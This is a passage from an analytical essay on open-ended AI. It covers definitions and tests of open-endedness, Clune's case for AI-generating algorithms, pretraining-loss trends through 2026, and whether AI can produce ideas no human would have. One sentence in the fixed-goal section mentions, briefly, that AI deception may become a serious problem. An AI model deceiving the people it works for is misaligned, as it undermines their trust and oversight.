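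The compression version doesn't help, because the coin-toss program passes it. Each further artifact the observer sees before artifact 100 must shorten the observer's encoding of it by at least one bit. An observer who has seen only the first artifact must therefore need at least 98 bits to encode artifact 100. With the coin-toss program, the observer needs 99, one bit more than the minimum for any system that passes.

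Hughes and colleagues reply that the choice of loss determines what counts as interesting. The research student ignores a paper's font and pays attention to its method. An observer who cared only about the share of ones in the string would soon expect about half, and the coin tosses would stop being novel. But they also require the observer to fix the loss without any knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts and invent more interesting ones. So someone who chose to count every digit can't change the loss after seeing the coin-toss program.

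These conditions are a useful test for people who have already decided what matters to them. They can reject a system that repeats itself or whose output is unrelated to its past. Passing the test shows much less, because the conditions measure only how much there is to predict and how much the past helps. Hughes and colleagues wanted to formalise a remark by the researcher Lisa Soros that "we'll be surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect". Coin tosses don't make sense in retrospect, but remembering them lowers the loss just as understanding would. Someone still has to choose a loss that rewards understanding, which is much the same problem that OMNI gives to a language model.

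### Definitions and measures from artificial life

Soros and Stanley's four conditions from 2014 concern how a system works rather than what it produces. Hughes and colleagues see learnability, in their definition, as a generalisation of Soros and Stanley's minimal criterion, and novelty as close to the conditions about new ways of meeting that criterion and unlimited complexity. They also compare the condition that individuals decide how to interact with the world to their own rule that the observer can't intervene, which seems a stretch. A programmer can partly check Soros and Stanley's conditions by reading the code. But Soros and Stanley proposed them as necessary conditions, so a system could meet all four and not be open-ended.

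*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) requires only that, at every point, the process will later produce something the observer considers new. The process must therefore produce infinitely many different things, because however many it has produced so far, there must be another to come.

They point out that trivial processes satisfy the definition. An agent could set itself the goal of counting to 10, then to 11, then to 12, or aim for higher and higher speeds that approach but never reach its top speed. They suggest that a demanding observer might accept only what is "interestingly new", or that the agent should have to invent new kinds of goals as well as new goals. Hughes and colleagues' definition does better on counting, because an observer who spots the pattern can predict every later number. Neither definition excludes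 the coin-toss program for an observer who cares about every digit.

Researchers in artificial life mostly measure trends in particular digital worlds. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) write in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* that the field largely agrees on what to look for, including a continuing supply of new adaptations and continuing growth in complexity. Researchers agree less about what produces these.

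Bedau's activity statistics track how long components such as genes persist, on the assumption that useful ones tend to last. Researchers often compare the results with a "shadow" run in which survival is random, to see how much persistence is due to chance. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) objects that someone has to choose the components beforehand, and that the statistics miss components that acquire new functions. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, but the statistics would count them as the same component throughout.

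A later set of measures, MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems), first excludes organisms whose descendants soon die out. It then measures change, novelty, complexity and ecological variety among the rest. López-Díaz and colleagues say that some of these measures make sense only in the digital world Avida.

*A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) combines five methods of analysis into a single test of whether adaptive novelty and complexity keep growing. Such tests are less likely than a simple count of new things to mistake random variation for adaptive novelty, because random variants rarely survive long in competition. But they work best in worlds with births, deaths and inheritance, and it is less clear how to apply them to a system that writes proofs.

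Passing every test may also not be enough to show that a system is open-ended. In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor (2020) discusses a simple evolving program whose creator, Hintze, says it meets all the proposed requirements for open-ended evolution. Hintze concluded that researchers should work on defining complexity and diversity instead of pursuing open-endedness.

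### Can any test settle the question?

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham think that trying to measure open-endedness misses the point, because every measure relies on a model of what the system does, and an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model. They analysed eight long runs of Stringmol, a digital world in which strings of code copy each other and parasites evolve to exploit the copying. According to Channon and colleagues, Stepney and Hickinbotham recommend starting with general measures and then designing specific ones for the innovations that appear.

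Hughes and colleagues reply that the question becomes objective once the observer is fixed. The observer could be people who try to predict the artifacts, a language model that judges them, or a program that learns to predict them as they appear. For example, researchers could show three groups of people the first 20, 50 and 100 tasks from an OMNI-EPIC run, respectively, and ask each group to tell the real later tasks from fakes. If every group did worse on tasks further ahead, and the groups that had seen more tasks did better, this would be evidence that the tasks were novel and learnable for those people.

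This answers only part of the objection, because the observer's loss can't adapt to something unforeseen, even though its predictions can. If the loss depends only on the length of the creatures' code, the observer won't detect when the creatures begin to cooperate. The experiment with three groups also couldn't show what would happen after the run ended.

Reading a program's code instead of watching its output doesn't always help. A program could run another program and print the next whole number after each step, until the other program stops. A method that could always tell whether the first program prints forever could also tell whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. A proof may still be possible for a particular system, but no single test can work for all of them.

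Some researchers treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), for example, places current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents. This fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no classification, since experiments can compare how long two systems keep producing novel results but can't show that either would do so forever.

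### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several newer proposals add requirements that might exclude noise. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world in which language-model agents create artifacts that other agents can build on. Under some conditions, such as abundant resources, the agents produced more highly novel artifacts but less complex ones, with a complexity score of 0.63 compared with 0.73 when the agents had creative personalities. The paper concludes that novelty has to come with persistence, long lines of descent and rising complexity. The coin-toss program would meet the first two requirements, since every digit persists and every artifact descends from the one before. It might also meet the third, depending on how complexity was measured.

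López-Díaz and colleagues propose a measure called Ω, which is high when a system keeps entering different repeating patterns and stays in each for a long time. It is zero for a system that settles into one pattern and for one that never repeats anything, so the coin-toss program scores zero. They tested it on simulated networks of 100 on-off switches over a million steps. They describe Ω as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness, and a system can score high without its patterns becoming more complex.

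Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, look at what a system could build instead of what it has built. In their view, an open-ended system searches everything it can make by combining a small set of basic operations, and reuses those operations in very different environments. The reuse is important because even the number 1 and the rule "add one" generate infinitely many results. They also mention epiplexity, a recent measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Random digits should score low because they have no such structure, so epiplexity may be a better basis for a loss than counting digits.

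Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They base their own definition on reward. The bit-equivalent of a reward is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn that reward on average. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

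Most standard problems fail this test. With eight slot machines, an agent never needs more than three bits to specify which one to play, however long it plays. An endless row of unrelated machines fails too. After 1,000 tries, an agent has tested at most 1,000 machines, so specifying one of them takes about 10 bits, and doubling the number of tries adds only one more bit.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that passes, with an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 16 percent of the values are positive. The agent chooses which switches to turn on and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. An agent that considers only the first M switches never needs more than M bits. One that considers all of them at once turns on so many bad switches that its expected reward has no lower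 limit. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can succeed by starting with a few switches and gradually considering more.

This proves that an environment is open-ended in Zhu and Van Roy's sense, and the coin-toss program fails their test because nothing it prints earns a reward. But the switches aren't much more interesting than the coin tosses. Each switch is independent of the others, so learning about one doesn't help with the next, and none is a stepping stone. The definition also requires a reward, which novelty search was designed to do without. So far it covers only problems in which actions don't affect later situations, and they leave other environments to future work.

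### How much information can a fixed program produce?

Some limits apply whichever measure is used. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, prove one about programs that get nothing from outside. Their proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. It goes roughly like this:

1. Take a fixed program with a fixed starting state and no random or outside input.
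2. Anyone can reproduce its first n results by running it and stopping at n. A full description of those results therefore needs only the program, the starting state and the number n, or about K + 2 log₂ n bits, where K is the length of the program and starting state.
3. Suppose every new result added at least c bits that couldn't be worked out from the earlier ones. The description would then need at least cn bits.
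4. For large n, cn is greater than K + 2 log₂ n, so the program can't keep adding new information at that rate.

A program of 10,000 bits can produce a million results that together contain only about 10,040 bits of information. If each result added one new bit, they would contain a million bits.

A program can't escape this limit by rewriting itself, because the original program determines all the rewrites. A group of such programs can't escape it either, as Hegelich and colleagues accept. They propose giving the group a lasting external memory of unlimited size. The group could then store any amount, but if nothing new comes in from outside, the same short description still covers everything in the memory.

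The theorem is less restrictive than it may sound, because it counts the length of a description and ignores the time needed to carry it out. A short program can list every proof that follows from a set of axioms, starting with the shortest. The program contains very little information by this measure, yet it would eventually print proofs that no mathematician had thought of. Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed program can generate endless apparent complexity, though they don't consider listing everything to be intelligent. A human observer could keep learning from such a program indefinitely, even though an observer with unlimited time would learn nothing from it beyond its code.

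The theorem is also easy to get around, because each coin toss adds one bit of new information. Laboratory results add information too, and they can help a system predict other experiments.

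## Does superhuman AI require open-endedness?

Researchers make two different claims about open-endedness and superhuman AI, one about how to build it and one about what it must be like. Clune argues that an algorithm that learns how to produce general AI, partly by inventing its own problems, will probably succeed before people who design general AI piece by piece. Hughes and colleagues argue that any ASI must itself be open-ended. Either claim could be true without the other. Clune notes in *AI-GAs* that someone could set an AI-generating algorithm the target of passing the Turing test and let it halt on success. It would then produce general AI without being open-ended. An open-ended algorithm could also produce new music forever without ever producing general AI.

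### Clune's argument for AI-generating algorithms

In 2019 Clune thought nearly everyone in machine learning was following what he called the manual path. Researchers on this path discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and somebody later has to combine them into a single machine. Clune listed more than 50 candidate blocks, including attention, writable memory, planning and causal reasoning, and called the list very incomplete. The successful combinations he knew of used about six to thirteen blocks. Combining dozens might take an effort like the Apollo programme, but science mostly rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year.

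An AI-generating algorithm would learn the blocks instead. Clune's plan has three pillars:

- Learned architectures. An algorithm searches for the layout of the neural network, which engineers usually design by hand. By 2019 such searches had already set records on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.
- Learned learning algorithms. A slow outer loop adjusts how an agent learns, and a fast inner loop is the agent's own learning. Evolution worked this way when it produced brains that learn within a lifetime.
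- Generated environments. The system makes its own training tasks, including their scoring rules, and presents them in an order that suits the learner.

Clune considered the third pillar the hardest and the least studied. One way to build it is to fix a final test and reward the generator for tasks that prepare an agent for that test. His team tried this with Generative Teaching Networks, in which one neural network makes images and a second trains on them. The program adjusts the first network according to how well the second recognizes real handwritten digits. The resulting images don't look like digits to people, but the second network learned from them four times faster than from real ones. Clune doubted that using a fixed test would work for a goal as distant as general AI. For that goal he preferred the open-ended approach, in which the system keeps generating varied tasks and general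 AI eventually emerges as the solution to some of them.

His case for expecting this path to win has four premises:

1. Learned systems keep replacing hand-designed ones, so learning will eventually take over the design of AI too.
2. Evolution produced the human mind, so an algorithm of this kind can work.
3. Any score for general intelligence would be useless or deceptive for most of the way there.
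4. Computing power keeps growing, and AI-generating algorithms can use as much of it as there is.

Clune held the conclusion with "high uncertainty". He also expected the manual path to produce the more useful systems in the near and middle term.

### What evolution proves

Clune calls learning as much as possible the only approach "we are certain can work". He also says that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". Ajeya Cotra attempted an estimate in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), by treating the nervous systems of all animals as computers. She assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any one time for roughly a billion years, with an average nervous system like that of a tiny worm, which might perform 10⁴ operations per second:

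10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations.

That is a hundred trillion times as much as a training run of 10²⁷ operations. If the largest runs grew fourfold every year, closing the gap would take about 23 years. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made a similar estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), and concluded that a straightforward simulation would be out of reach even after another century of Moore's law.

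These figures could be far too high or too low. They cover only the neurons and leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies, oceans and weather. On the other hand, evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and most of those worms contributed nothing to the human brain. Clune predicts that a good abstraction of evolution would reduce the computation by orders of magnitude. That seems likely, but we can't estimate how many from POET and its successors, because nobody knows how far obstacle courses are from general intelligence.

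Shulman and Bostrom also raise a more basic problem. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one in a billion planets like Earth. Everyone who wonders whether evolution can produce intelligence will still live on a planet where it did, just as they would if it succeeded on every such planet. So evolution's success on Earth doesn't by itself show that it usually succeeds. A low success rate would also increase the computation required. If one run in a billion succeeds and each takes 10⁴¹ operations, a success requires 10⁵⁰ operations on average.

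Some of the evidence avoids this problem. Crows and octopuses are good at solving problems, and they evolved much of that ability separately from our ancestors. Humans would exist whether or not crows were clever, so their cleverness is evidence that some of the later steps aren't terribly unlikely. It isn't evidence about the steps that all animals share, such as the origin of complex cells. It is also limited because no other lineage went on to invent science.

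How much the selection effect matters also depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under one rule, the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers like them exist, such as the theory that intelligence evolves easily. Other rules don't give people this reason to favour that theory.

Evolution is therefore good evidence that a blind process can produce general intelligence, but we can infer little from it about how long an artificial version would take. To claim that a route is the fastest, we need evidence about that time.

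### A fixed goal that worked

For the third premise, Clune borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman in which someone tries to produce human-level intelligence by starting with bacteria and breeding the ones that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so the scores couldn't guide the breeding until something about as clever as a child had appeared.

But engineers found a score that, unlike an IQ test for bacteria, responds to small improvements from the beginning. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model reads an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The score is the model's loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist writes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from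 training a predictor on a very large body of data.

The best evidence against Clune's third premise is that gradient descent, starting from random weights and pursuing one fixed objective, produced systems that can write programs, translate and discuss philosophy. Deception may still be a serious problem on the way to more advanced systems, but it didn't stop a search with a fixed objective from reaching these abilities.

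Clune's side can fairly reply that the text came from an open-ended process. People spent thousands of years collecting stepping stones and writing them down, and a language model learns from that archive. I think this is right as history, but for someone choosing how to build an AI, it favors copying what cultural evolution produced, because that takes much less effort than rerunning the process.

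The 2019 paper already contained the first step towards this view. It describes AI-generating algorithms as a bet on learning in simulated worlds, but suggests giving the environment generator internet access to speed things up.

By 2022 Clune was arguing that AI would go further by building on huge human datasets, a point Hughes and colleagues take up. *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), an experiment he had worked on at OpenAI, shows why. The team trained a neural network to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, then improved it with reinforcement learning until it could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player around 20 minutes. The same reinforcement learning earned almost no reward when it started from random weights. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC went further in this direction by using language models to identify what is interesting.

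The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Language models replaced a lot of hand-written software for translation and grammar. But people designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, and chose the training objective. The first two pillars contributed little to the field's biggest success, and data from the internet took the place of the third.

But Clune was probably right to stress training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of published methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their runs were tiny by current standards. The data improved through wider collection and better filtering of web text, so the result supports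 the importance of data but doesn't show that environments need to be generated.

Clune had also allowed that a few building blocks might be enough. He wrote that if a system learned everything from a few basic principles, "it seems more like an AI-GA approach" than manual engineering. This makes his forecast hard to test, because the success of a simple hand-designed method could count as evidence for either approach.

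The fourth premise doesn't separate the two paths either. Pretraining has used far more computing power than any open-ended algorithm. Clune himself thought the manual path used computation more efficiently, and said he would be much more confident in AI-generating algorithms if vastly more computation became available overnight.

### From making discoveries to a method of construction

Hughes and colleagues start from foundation models, so the cost of evolution is no objection to them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

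1. An ASI does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People and societies gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so invention is among those tasks.
3. An ASI must therefore be open-ended.
4. By their definition, a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended.
5. Open-ended invention is a skill that comes from experience. A system has to try things and adapt to the results, and a dataset that could teach this would be very hard to collect in advance, because people seldom record how their inventions came about.
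6. The fastest path to ASI therefore combines foundation models with open-ended algorithms.

The second step is reasonable. A system that couldn't invent anything would be worse than human scientists at science, and few people would call it superhuman. But the third step requires more than the second step establishes. A system that out-invented every scientist for a century and then ran out of ideas would still count as ASI. It would need to be open-ended only up to some time horizon, which is a much weaker condition than inventing forever.

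The definition of open-endedness causes another difficulty because it requires the observer to be able to learn from the output. An ASI might make discoveries that no human could follow. Hughes and colleagues say that a system whose products outgrow human understanding "would no longer be open-ended for human observers". Such a system could still be superhuman, so being open-ended for humans can't be essential to ASI. Hughes and colleagues want an ASI that people can learn from because it would be safer and more useful. That is a good reason to build that kind of ASI, but it doesn't show that other kinds are impossible. They could choose a more capable observer instead, perhaps the ASI itself, but then we could infer little from the claim about what humans would see.

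The largest gap in the argument is between the third step, which describes what a finished system does, and the last, which recommends a way of building it. A system's ability to produce new results doesn't show how it was trained. A mathematician may spend twenty years learning from textbooks, which are a fixed record, and then prove new theorems. AlphaGo found moves that surprised professionals after training with a single fixed reward for winning.

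Steps 4 and 5 are supposed to bridge this gap, but Hughes and colleagues qualify both. They accept that a suitable dataset could exist in principle, since any ASI will have consumed a finite amount of data by the time it is finished. They claim only that nobody could collect it efficiently beforehand. They also accept that a model's output depends on its prompt, so a model with fixed weights might keep recombining ideas if something outside it checked the results. AlphaEvolve works much like this, with a frozen language model, an archive and an evaluator.

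The remaining claim is that an ASI must at some point learn from evidence that wasn't in its original data. This is surely true for the natural sciences. Nobody could have worked out the mass of the Higgs boson from the books available in 1900, because measuring it required a collider. But a system can meet this requirement by running experiments that people choose, without setting its own problems, keeping an archive of stepping stones or having a model of interestingness.

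### Did training on collected data reach a plateau?

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues also predicted that progress from models "trained on passive data by scaling alone will soon plateau" and would not be enough to reach ASI. One of their reasons was that high-quality text might soon run out.

OpenAI's loss figures, which Pachocki published in November 2026, allow a partial check. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If p is always 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p is always 0.6, the loss is 0.51.

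METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's newest model assigned to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year at first and about 17 percent a year afterwards.

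The earlier years do look like a plateau. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, so scaling still worked when OpenAI tried it. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

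In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the curve was flat and then steep because OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the flat stretch reflects one company's difficulties and is weak evidence about the limits of the method, and the steep stretch may not last. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

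The prediction is hard to test if read literally, because it concerns scaling alone and no company has only scaled. Raschka would like the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods. Patel and Han's experiment suggests that better methods and data made a large difference. Companies may also train on text written by models, and it isn't clear whether that counts as passive data. But most readers in 2024 would have taken the prediction to mean that pretraining was about to stop yielding worthwhile gains, and by the end of 2026 that had not happened.

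The other half of Hughes and colleagues' prediction, that passive data wouldn't be enough, has held up better. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

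Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, from a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no change. The blogger nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each began improving about twice as fast, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The different dates would make sense if each company's progress sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

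Lower loss doesn't translate directly into ability, either. The recent break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in two broad indices of capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models benefit from giving longer answers.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

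The reinforcement learning behind these gains is not obviously open-ended. A model attempts a mathematical problem or a programming task, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. Each task has a fixed goal, and the basic method does not reward novelty or preserve stepping stones. OpenAI and Anthropic both train models this way after pretraining, and in 2026 their models settled famous open problems in mathematics.

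This counts against the view that only a search without fixed goals can get far. It doesn't count against Hughes and colleagues in the same way, because they treat AlphaGo as open-ended and list reinforcement learning among their four paths to open-ended foundation models, alongside self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary algorithms. Their position fits the evidence rather well, but partly because it is so broad. If training towards a fixed reward can count as open-ended, the claim that ASI needs open-endedness is no reason to prefer POET or the Darwin Gödel Machine to what the large companies already do.

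David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make a related argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They say that AI is approaching the limits of what it can learn from human data in mathematics, programming and science, and that agents will have to learn mostly from their own experience. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They expect future agents to learn over months or years instead of within single conversations, and to get their rewards from measured results. A fitness assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

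Silver and Sutton agree with Hughes and colleagues that a fixed body of human text won't be enough for superhuman AI. But in the fitness example the user decides what the agent should improve, and the agent needs no archive and no way to judge what is interesting. An agent could learn from experience for years without ever choosing a problem of its own. The success of reinforcement learning since 2024 is good evidence for Silver and Sutton's view, but it supports Clune's only where the two overlap.

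Automated research comes closer to what Clune had in mind, because his first two pillars involve AI improving the methods of machine learning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. According to Udinmwen's summary of that report, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the coding tasks for running finished models.

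Clune predicted that learning systems would take over the design of machine learning, and these figures suggest that this is beginning to happen. But the agents doing this work are language models trained on human text, not products of an outer loop that started from scratch. The figures also measure tasks that researchers gave the agents. OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, decisions that an open-ended algorithm is supposed to make itself.

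This may mean that choosing problems is the missing ability, as Clune and Hughes and colleagues would expect, or only that OpenAI prefers to leave those choices to people. A direct test would give two copies of the same model equal computation. One would train on tasks that people chose, and the other would generate its own tasks and keep an archive of what it learned. If the second did clearly better on new problems, and its lead grew with more computation, that would be strong evidence for the open-ended route. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison with a leading model.

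## Can such systems have ideas that no human would have?

Clune thinks AI-generating algorithms would be worth building even if engineers reached general AI first. One reason he gives in *AI-GAs* is that different algorithms, or different runs of the same one, would presumably produce different kinds of intelligence, "including different, alien cultures". He argues that building AI by hand would produce much less variety, because engineers can only design minds they can imagine.

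Clune wants many kinds of artificial mind partly for science. Biologists have only one evolving system to study, life on Earth, and researchers who study intelligence have the same problem. With many artificial minds to compare, they could see which features every intelligence needs and which are accidents of our history. Clune calls meeting such minds and learning from them "the ultimate form of cultural travel", and he expects many kinds of mind to make more discoveries than one kind would.

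This is still a prediction. Two runs can differ only as far as their tasks allow. Two programs that master noughts and crosses, for example, will both end up never losing. Runs that rely on the same language model also start from the same stock of human ideas.

It helps to separate three ways in which an idea can be foreign to human thinking:

- Independent: the system found it without learning from human examples.
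- Unlikely: no person would have proposed it, at least not for a very long time.
- Incomprehensible: people can't understand it even after seeing it.

An idea can have one of these properties without the others. A program that teaches itself chess may rediscover a textbook opening, an idea that is independent but not unlikely. A language model may combine two papers when no single person would have read both, and the result could be unlikely but easy to understand.

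### Go and chess

The best-known example of an idea that a human would be unlikely to have is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, in March 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and David Silver later said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned from human games before it played against itself, so the move wasn't fully independent of human play. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules of Go and chess and learned both games entirely by playing against itself.

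Lee said of AlphaGo's play, "It made me question human creativity." *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how other professionals' play changed. It uses KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each of 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021 with the best move the program could find. The quality of human play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs.

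Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and their new moves got better. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09.

Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the improvement. About 60 percent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in professional Go may have contributed. KataGo might also favour moves in a style that players had picked up from similar programs. Still, the timing and the checks on memorisation suggest players learned something general from the programs.

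Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people AlphaZero's ideas directly. They used a filter to find chess concepts that were new but learnable:

1. Search AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that go with particular plans.
2. Keep the patterns that contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.
3. Keep those that another AI program can learn from examples.
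4. Pick chess positions that illustrate each remaining concept and use them as puzzles.

Four grandmasters solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
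| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move. This weakened the black king's defence, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move and called AlphaZero's idea "clever". Chess players learn early not to trade a queen for less valuable pieces, so they rarely look for such plans.

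The sample was tiny, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's analysis, so some of the gains may come from practice or easier puzzles. One grandmaster found the right move for a concept about gaining space before studying it, then missed the move in a later puzzle. More importantly, the researchers selected concepts that could be taught to another program. People can probably learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but because of this selection the experiment can't show how many they could never learn.

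Both studies suggest that people overlook some unlikely ideas out of habit but can use them once they have seen them. This may not carry over to other fields. Hughes and colleagues point out that people can learn from AlphaGo largely because people invented Go. They add that this kind of self-play can't by itself make scientific discoveries that combine insights from different fields.

### Images that only a network can use

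Generative Teaching Networks, in which a generator makes training images for a learner, produced something much stranger. Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Teaching Networks*, trained the generator by repeating these steps:

1. Create a new learner with random weights and a randomly chosen layout.
2. Train it for a few steps on the generator's images.
3. Test it on real images.
4. Work out how each of the generator's weights affected the test result, and adjust them so that the next learner does better.

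This procedure does not reward the generator for realistic images. In Uber's article of the same title, Clune, Rawal and colleagues (2019) compare the images to basketball drills, such as dribbling two balls, which help players without resembling a real game.

On handwritten digits, a learner reached 98.9 percent accuracy after 32 training steps and 4,096 generated images, less than a tenth as many as in the real training set. Many of the images didn't look like digits, though they became much more recognisable towards the end of the sequence, when the learner had nearly stopped improving. For small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the generated images were unrecognisable, but learners trained on them reached a given level of performance four times faster than learners trained on real photographs.

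These images are the closest example so far of useful artifacts that people can't understand. But they still depend on human data, because real labelled images guided every adjustment to the generator. It is also unclear whether they contain anything deep. Such and colleagues note that the images resemble the meaningless pictures that fool image classifiers, so the generator may mostly be exploiting quirks of neural networks. The researchers also speculate that human brains might be able to learn quickly from unnatural images made for them, but nobody has tested this.

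### The pull of human text

OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and the Darwin Gödel Machine all rely on language models to suggest or judge what comes next. These models learned from human writing, so their ideas can't be independent of human ideas in the way AlphaZero's were. They could still have ideas that people would be unlikely to have, unless they keep returning to the most common human ones.

*Artificial Hivemind* measured how repetitive language models are. Each model was asked 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and its answers to the same question were scored for similarity, where 1 means the same. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79 percent of model-question pairs. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river. Using several models instead of one may therefore add less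 variety than expected.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same question will score as similar even if their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs of the original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But nobody asked people the same questions, so we don't know how much more repetitive the models are than a group of people.

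Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. About 80 percent of the 750 answers included a river, but 6 percent included a rare comparison, one that appeared in fewer than seven answers. Open-ended algorithms need only some suggestions to be unusual, because they can generate a thousand, keep the rare ones and build on those. Most of the different comparisons appeared only when a model offered a list of metaphors instead of one, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that better prompting reliably made answers more varied.

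An archive could therefore reduce the sameness, as long as the system can tell a promising oddity from a useless one.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

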